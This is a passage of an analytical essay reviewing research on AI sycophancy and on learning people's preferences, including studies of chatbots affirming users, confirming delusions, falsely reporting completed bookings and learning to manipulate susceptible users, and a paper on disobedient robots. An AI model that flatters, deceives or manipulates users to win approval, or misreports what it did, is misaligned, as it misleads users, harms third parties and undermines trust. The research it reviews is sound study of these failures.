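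The paper, published in *Science*, reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In a draft with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the counts for each model. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user in 39.1 per cent of the replies that clearly took a side, and the models did so in 87.4 per cent on average. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, and more than twice the human rate. Most readers would take "49 per cent more often" to mean a much smaller gap, with the models endorsing the user in only about 58 per cent of replies.

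That comparison leaves out most of the replies because they did not clearly take a side. The table shows how much leaving them out matters, and its second column is calculated from the same counts.

| Who replied | Endorsed the user, among replies that took a side | Clearly endorsed the user, among all replies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 18% |
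| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 40% |

Mistral-7B clearly endorsed users about as often as people did. The main difference was that it rarely told users they were wrong. The second column is less reliable than the first because human annotators often disagreed about whether a reply endorsed the user explicitly, did so only by implication, or stayed neutral. The headline figure is better read as showing that the models rarely objected than that every second reply praised the user.

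Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. One writer had found no bins in a park and left rubbish hanging from a tree. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The human rate of siding with the writer is zero only because the researchers selected the posts this way. Among the models, the rate ranged from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen.

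In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy but questions the comparison with humans, because popular comments from strangers may be a poor guide to how people talk to someone they know, and friends flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

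In a reply quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right comparison depends on the assistant's role, and that people often expect one system to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute as the comparison because many users think of AI as neutral. This is a good defence, since a user who takes an assistant for an impartial judge will give its support more weight than a friend's. But their figures therefore measure only how far assistants fall short of a neutral outsider. If the widower asks his companion to be a friend, nobody yet knows how much more it flatters him than a friend would.

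### What one conversation changed

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts, then read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to defend the participant or to disapprove.

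The table gives the effect of the flattering reply compared with the critical one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale and as a percentage.

| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

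Seventy-five per cent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. The flattering replies rarely mentioned how the other person might see things, which may explain part of the effect. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

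Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and those who received them were more willing to use the same model again. A developer who trained on these ratings would have rewarded the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

Both results are weakened because the experiments compared flattery only with disapproval, never with a neutral reply or no reply. In the live chat, one version of the chatbot treated the user's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treated it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the groups could therefore arise partly because the critical chatbot talked people into feeling guilty. The ratings also reveal little about whether people would choose flattery over good advice, since most of us would prefer a chatbot that defends us to one instructed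 to condemn us whatever we tell it. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition but found that people often took neutral replies as support.

The researchers also chose ambiguous disputes for the live chat, ones that people could reasonably see either way. Some participants were presumably in the right, so they weren't mistaken to feel more certain, and an apology might have been the wrong thing to offer. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm in this respect, because the community had judged the writer to be at fault, but participants in that study had no relationship of their own to lose.

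*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a fairer test of what people choose. Each of 500 people talked briefly to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering chatbot got 54.6 per cent of the choices, well above the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so they mostly wanted it for something else.

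### What users of Claude approved of

Experiments last minutes and give people an unfamiliar chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They had Claude models classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. They looked for three dangers: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't truly their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

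Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases a day. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

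In the risky conversations about beliefs, Claude agreed with what the user already suspected more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. Some users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as signs that somebody was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In the conversations about actions, users asked what to write to a partner or a date, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and came back for the next one.

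Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which the harm appeared to have happened. Approval was again above average where users had adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it. But it was far below average where users had sent a message Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". This is partly because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly.

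A person who regrets a message knows that something went wrong and can report it to the developer through a rating, but a person who now believes in a conspiracy doesn't know and thanks the assistant. If the town's AI learned from ratings, it would get some warning when it had put words in Ana's mouth, but none when it had successfully deceived her. Ratings are therefore least useful for catching the mistakes that laundering is meant to correct.

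Ratings don't reliably capture regret, because users have to return to the same conversation to record it. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a cruel message that an assistant wrote, sends it, and loses a friend over it a month later, the thumbs-up will still be on record.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out risky replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from progressively larger sets of them. The share of risky replies selected should have risen with the size of the set if the model favoured them, and fallen if it disfavoured them, but it changed little. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore favoured risky replies less than users' raw ratings did, but it did little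 to prevent them.

The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers one company's assistant and examines each conversation alone, so it can't follow users over time. The classifying models made mistakes, and the model that judged the test replies was inconsistent. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so it is unclear how users would have rated a more careful reply to the same question. Risky conversations became more common in the rated set during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or people's willingness to confide in a chatbot had changed.

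They also suggest that people may approve of these conversations because they really want to defer to someone. Deferring isn't always harmful, as when patients defer to doctors. On their account, what matters is whether the advice leaves people with true beliefs and with actions that fit their own values, and a transcript seldom shows what those values are.

### Learning more and liking it less

The effect of an assistant's help is easier to test in schoolwork than in personal advice, because an exam can show whether the help was good for the student. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised with an AI assistant that gave full answers did worse on an exam than students who practised without AI, but they did not think they had learned less. Like the Claude users with false beliefs, they could not have reported the harm in a rating because they hadn't noticed it.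 Students whose assistant gave hints instead did about as well on the exam as those who practised without AI, so the lost learning came from the kind of help the first group got. Denton and colleagues would call the version that gave full answers an example of alignment myopia.

People in a newer experiment seem to have noticed the difference. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes how Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot affirmed their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings.

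People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it and enjoyed the conversation more, and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed answers. The ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effects as the affirming one, which supports Cheng and colleagues' finding that assistants tend to side with the user without special instructions.

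Hall and Hart ask whether AI makes people think lazily or whether people's taste for validation leads AI to do so, and they lean towards the second answer. Their experiment can't fully support it. Each person met only one chatbot, so nobody turned down the challenging one knowing that it would teach them more. The experiment also measured whether people felt they had learned, and the exam study shows that this feeling is a poor guide to actual learning. Longer answers don't necessarily reflect better decisions about the relationship either.

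If people can tell that a conversation taught them something, a developer could ask them to rate how much they learned as well as how much they enjoyed it. Ana might give a reply four stars for pleasantness and two for what she learned. The developer would then have to decide how much to count each rating, but it would at least know that they differ.

### When people want comfort

The flattering replies may still have been good for the people who rated them highly. Someone who has just quarrelled with a partner may want comfort, know that it is comfort, and be glad of it the next morning. A friend who answers every complaint with the other side of the argument is tiresome and sometimes cruel. On a hedonistic view, feeling better for an evening is itself part of a good life.

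*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human listener, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. People assigned to a human rated the conversation about the same whichever they had chosen. So some people want emotional support from an AI and have a better experience when they get it, but giving it to everyone would serve many people less well than a human listener would.

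But an assistant can comfort people without agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of their replies separately from the content, and a warm tone did not change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Even the disapproving chatbot in the live chat had instructions to stay polite and empathetic. An assistant could tell Ana that it can see why she is hurt and that her sister may have had a reason. These results weaken Meng's worry that less sycophancy must mean less empathy, though nobody has shown that people would like such an assistant as much as a flatterer.

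A harder case is a distressed person who asks for something specific. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Eunna Lee (2026) gave three models a conversation in which a thirty-year-old has had a terrible day, feels past their prime and asks which luxury item would make them look impressive. In one variant, the person instead asks how to meet someone famous, and in another, how to lose weight, perhaps with drugs and surgery. Each model answered 300 times.

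| Model | Told the user that this wouldn't solve the problem | Helped the user pursue it as a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

Lee criticizes Claude for withholding information that an adult is entitled to, and GPT and Grok for undercutting their own warning by going on to help, since a user in distress may hear only the part that suits them. Lee thinks an assistant should support the person and add one brief suggestion that the trouble may lie elsewhere, without arguing against the request. Giving a warning and then helping seems reasonable to most people when the request is for a handbag, and it is close to what OpenAI asks for in its rules, but it is more worrying when the request is for appetite suppressants. Lee measured only what the models wrote, so the figures can't show which kind of reply left anyone better off.

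Most of this research has the same gap. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do after one chat, but did not find out whether anyone apologized or whether the relationships of those who didn't were worse a month later. Someone who always takes the blame might benefit from hearing for once that they were right. Longer trials would help. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized ones, neither of which found that sustained use of AI had lasting benefits for people's mental health or well-being. In one, people readily acted on an AI's advice about their lives but were no better off for it. That counts against the hope that approval tracks welfare, though it isn't evidence that the advice did harm.

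Whether these assistants serve their users is worth investigating because some people rely on them in serious personal matters. Lee's article on Hall and Hart cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, in which 44 per cent had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 18 per cent said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice.

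Flattering a user about a quarrel can also harm the other person in it. Suppose Chloe asks an assistant whether she was wrong to mock Ben, and it assures her that she was only being honest. Chloe may feel better and may even be better off, but Ben doesn't get his apology. An AI that served the whole town would therefore have a reason to tell Chloe the truth even if flattery were good for her. This may be the firmest conclusion to draw from the experiments, since making people less willing to make amends is likely to hurt someone else, whatever it does for the user.

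Developers can reduce flattery. Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti simulated 1,280 conversations between eight models and users with delusions. Replies that affirmed a delusion fell by 74 per cent when the models were told not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user. The users were simulated, so the result doesn't show that the instruction would protect real ones, but it suggests that a company whose assistant still flatters people has chosen to allow it.

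In ordinary conversations, the simplest remedy would be for the assistant to ask, as good friends do, "Do you want my opinion, or do you just want to talk?" Ana's answer is a better guide to what she wants than a rating she gives afterwards. Asking also respects users who want comfort without assuming that everyone does. It doesn't help users who are losing touch with reality, who would ask for an opinion and expect agreement. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that talking to an AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to talk to one, so users' answers may also become a weaker guide over time.

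## Can a machine learn people's interests without reshaping their wants?

An assistant that asks Ana what she wants has to judge how far to trust her answer, which may depend on what the assistant has been telling her. Her behaviour is also hard to interpret, because it reflects both her goals and her mistakes, and an AI sees only the combined result. An AI that must satisfy Ana can also do so by changing what she wants.

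### One choice, three explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer people's goals from their behaviour. Most assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. But if Ana overrates the next post every midnight and never at noon, her mistakes aren't random, so an AI would have to infer her goals and her mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an AI can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

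They describe a person as a pair. The reward function *R* scores every action in every situation, and the planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. A pair fits the person if

*p*(*R*) = *π*,

where *π* is what the person would do in every possible situation. Whatever *R* is, some planner fits, since one possible planner ignores the goal and produces *π* anyway. Behaviour therefore rules out no goal at all.

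The table gives three explanations of why Ana opens the Engaging feed at midnight.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she is doing at the time | Always picks what she wants most | The Engaging feed |
| A pleasant evening and a rested morning | Plans well by day, overrates the next post at midnight | Help with stopping |
| The opposite of whatever she is doing | Always picks what she wants least | Anything but the Engaging feed |

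All three explanations can predict every click Ana will ever make, so watching her for longer wouldn't help us choose between them. When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Given a description of what Ana does, the first and third explanations need hardly any extra code. The second must also specify how strong her midnight weakness is and when it starts.

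They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, absurd pairs like the third are close to the simplest that fit. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex, because a full account of human bias would have to explain details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite, in which Ana hates pleasant evenings and rested mornings and is as bad at avoiding them as the sensible explanation says she is at getting them.

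People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observation. One might be that people rarely pursue the exact opposite of what they want, and another that someone who regrets a choice probably made a mistake.

Looking inside the person could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. With a human brain, one would first have to know which activity represents the cards.

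The result is less of a practical barrier than it sounds, since a language model trained on human writing probably picks up many of the assumptions people share. But some useful assumptions are disputed. For example, an AI might assume that Ana's calm morning choices reveal her goals better than her midnight ones do. No record of her clicks could justify that assumption, so a company can't claim that its AI discovered what users really want from the data alone.

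### When guessing beats obeying

An imperfect guess at Ana's goals might still serve her better than following her orders would. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what its owner wants, then does what seems best. The owner knows what she wants but sometimes slips. The probability that she orders action *a* is proportional to

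exp(*Q*(*a*)/*β*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to her, and a higher *β* means more slips.

Suppose Ana is choosing between two trains, the better one is worth 2 more to her, and *β* is 2. She then orders the better train with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73. If her assistant always obeys, she loses 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 per trip on average. She would lose almost nothing if it had learned from many orders how she weighs price against speed.

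Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot with a correct model of its owner never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the owner ever gives mistaken orders. The more often her orders are mistaken, the more the robot can eventually gain over the obedient one, but the more slowly it learns from them.

An assistant with a wrong model of what a person cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. Suppose the assistant considers only price and speed, and Ana orders a slow, expensive train because it stops near her father's house. The assistant assumes the order is a mistake and books the fast train. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of the features their owners cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still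 did better than the obedient robot. So it is safer for an AI to consider too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a test of the robot's model. A robot that has seen only one order should nearly always be able to find some goal that explains it. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until the models improve.

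This is sensible advice, and the case for disobedience is weaker than the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that Ana's slips are random and her goals are fixed, and it doesn't count being overruled as a loss. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, by the same argument, a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from anyone who wasn't fully rational. In many cases the assistant has an easier option, such as asking Ana whether she meant to order the slow train.

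### Ratings given in hindsight

When Ana rates a conversation right after it ends, she is partly rating her own forecast of what will happen next, and the assistant can make that forecast more optimistic by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rated the conversation. The program that simulates outcomes doesn't need to read the assistant's claims, so exaggeration doesn't affect it.

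They tested the idea mainly on a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three products has it. During training, a larger language model played the customers and rated the conversations. Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction, but the value of what they bought fell below zero. In one case, this chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while a chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

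Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. In the table, a purchase scores −1 if the product lacks the required feature and up to 1 if it is the cheapest product with that feature. Buying nothing scores 0.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
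| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters. But the researchers told people which feature they needed, so the test shows that the chatbot served a want better, not that the purchase was good for anyone. The outcome was also a simple fact about a television, whereas a simulator would have to predict a year of the widower's life to rate his evenings with his companion in this way. Liang and colleagues accept that long and complicated consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

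*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that tries to infer why people do things. The researchers recorded 12 people's computer use for at least four days each. A language model listed what each person did, grouped actions that seemed to share a motive or to conflict, and inferred the motives behind them. It then grouped those inferences to infer more general motives. If a student has ChatGPT do her homework, an ordinary assistant might offer to do more of it. This system might infer that she has taken on too much and wants to learn, and reserve time in her calendar for studying.

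In 140 ratings, actions based on the inferred motives met people's underlying needs better than the alternatives and were just as useful immediately. In a separate evaluation, the inferences scored much higher for depth than those of an earlier method (1.17 against −0.37, on a scale from −3 to 3), but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). One of Zhao and colleagues' examples of a deep inference is that a user likes a certain writing program because it makes her feel like a serious academic. She might find that hard to check and might come to believe it because the AI suggested it.

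### Which self should judge?

Hindsight is a poor guide to a person's interests if the AI has changed that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on their state of mind, *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action may therefore score high under one state of mind and low under another, and each action the AI takes can change the world, *θ* or both.

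In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would score each one at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who scores each at +100. Suppose the AI has three chances to show him one, and both versions of Bob score being left alone at 0. In the table, *a*ₜ is the AI's action at step *t*, and *θ*₀, *θ*ₜ and *θ*_H are Bob's states of mind at the start, at that step and at the end.

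| Who judges | What the AI maximizes | Showing him three | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| His earlier self | Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; *θ*₀) | −300 | Leave him alone |
| His later self | Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; *θ*_H) | +300 | Show them |
| Whoever he is at each moment | Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; *θ*ₜ) | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Show them |
| Every self he could become | No total; each self must do at least as well as if left alone | −300 and +300 | Leave him alone |

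Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come closest to judging moment by moment. Assistants trained on ratings given after a reply or in hindsight come closer to using the later self's judgment. Relying on that judgment does little harm when someone is buying a television, because the purchase hardly changes what they want from one. It is much riskier with a companion that someone talks to every evening for a year.

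Serving a person's earlier preferences also causes problems, even though most people would side with Bob's earlier self. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him a believer even if he began to have doubts. An AI that follows this standard can also push people to change. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted this.

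Making the AI plan fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help. Turning Bob into a believer brings a gain only from the third step, so a short-sighted AI would leave him alone. But clickbait brings a gain immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted AI does more harm in that case.

The last standard in the table lets the AI influence someone only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as being left alone. Carroll and colleagues admit that this often permits no influence. The standard could stop a teacher from introducing a pupil to music he dislikes, even if he would come to love it. Bob's numbers could describe that pupil equally well, so we can't distinguish good influence from bad by the mathematics alone.

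A theory of welfare can sometimes settle such cases. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. Her later self approves, but that doesn't improve her health. Derek's case is harder because people disagree about whether an unhappy life spent on one's greatest ambition is a good one.

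### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Early evidence that chatbots could learn such influence came from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small, safety-trained language models of the time and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the main model had learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with extreme political views. When a booking system failed, it told users that their flights were booked.

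In one experiment, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged only them, giving the others proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed nothing unusual, presumably because they contained few prompts from such users. When the researchers had a similarly trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An AI's stated concern for someone's interests is therefore poor evidence that it serves those interests.

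The remedies only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. An assistant might ask, for example, whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather. A user who is persuaded to stay at home no longer wants the booking that the assistant couldn't provide.

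Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Their experiments show that training can find and exploit such users, but not how many real people are like them. Later evidence suggests that some are. In Sharma and colleagues' study, for example, some Claude users approved of conversations that had left them with false beliefs. But neither that study nor OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update described a model that singled out gullible users.

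An AI that knows Ana's motives and weaknesses can make a better guess at her interests, but it would also know how to win her approval without serving those interests. A company could reduce this danger by letting an assistant use what it knows about Ana to help her but never training it on her approval.

### Setting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the premise that AI systems will influence what people want whatever their developers intend. It criticizes the rule that every self must benefit as too cautious, and would instead have an AI pursue its best estimate of people's well-being within five limits:

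1. The AI should not create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
2. The person should not reject the course of events when looking back on it.
3. The AI should not move the person's wants too far or too fast.
4. It should not add to factual errors that affect what the person wants.
5. The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

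For the third limit, let *d*ₜ be the distance at time *t* between the wants Ana is expected to have with the AI and those she would have had under some baseline. The AI must then keep

*d*ₜ ≤ *δ* at every step, and Σ *d*ₜ ≤ *B* overall.

The proposal leaves open the choice of *δ*, *B*, the distance measure and the baseline. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor, while for other systems it might be as little intervention as possible.

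The formula treats good and bad changes alike. If the AI gets Ana interested in the piano and she stays interested, *d*ₜ remains above zero, and the sum will eventually exceed any fixed *B*. A baseline without the AI would also protect the low expectations that Jayamma formed at the brick kiln. *Constructive Alignment* recognizes that such a baseline is inadequate where existing wants reflect discrimination or addiction, and that someone must then decide which changes are improvements.

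The fourth and fifth limits seem more useful for now, because a developer can test whether an assistant leaves people with more false beliefs, or makes it harder for them to change course, without measuring how much their wants have changed. Both limits would count against the lies about bookings without stopping Ana from learning the piano.

### Changing what a society wants

An AI that serves a whole society gives people a reason to change what that society appears to want. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) groups the ways of doing this by the three choices behind any combined set of values: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them.

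Suppose that 40 of a town's 100 residents want Engaging as the default feed and 60 want Quiet. If the company counts only people who opened the app last week, and they include 36 who want Engaging and 24 who want Quiet, Engaging wins by 36 to 24. The company could also ask loaded questions or gerrymander the town into districts that favour Engaging. Or it could make Engaging the default for a year and then hold a fair count. If 15 of the residents who wanted Quiet had come to prefer Engaging by then, Engaging would win by 55 to 45.

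Baum's worst cases involve violence. An AI that follows the values of everyone now alive gives a faction a motive to kill its opponents, because only the survivors' values would count. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and because genocide killed so many of them, a count of today's values gives these concerns less weight than it otherwise would. If AI systems ever counted as members of society, someone could outvote everyone else by making many copies of an AI.

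Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes a society's combined values to suit whoever is acting. This includes teaching ethics, which most people would welcome, so someone has to distinguish good manipulation from bad. Society's combined values can't be the standard for this, since manipulation changes them. Baum concludes that developers need a separate ethical standard, or should not base an AI on society's values at all.

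The argument is sound, but the separate standard needn't be a complete theory of the good. Rules against killing, threatening, deceiving or excluding people would cover most of Baum's cases, and people of nearly every moral outlook support them. The rules would be less useful for judging the change in the 15 residents who came to like the Engaging feed, because nobody lied to them or forced them. For that, the town would have to ask whether those residents are better off.

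Welfare is harder to manipulate in this way than wants are. A company can persuade Ana to want the Engaging feed, but that won't make her less tired in the morning. The company would instead have to change how the town measures welfare, for example by dropping sleep from the list and keeping how much people say they enjoyed their evening.
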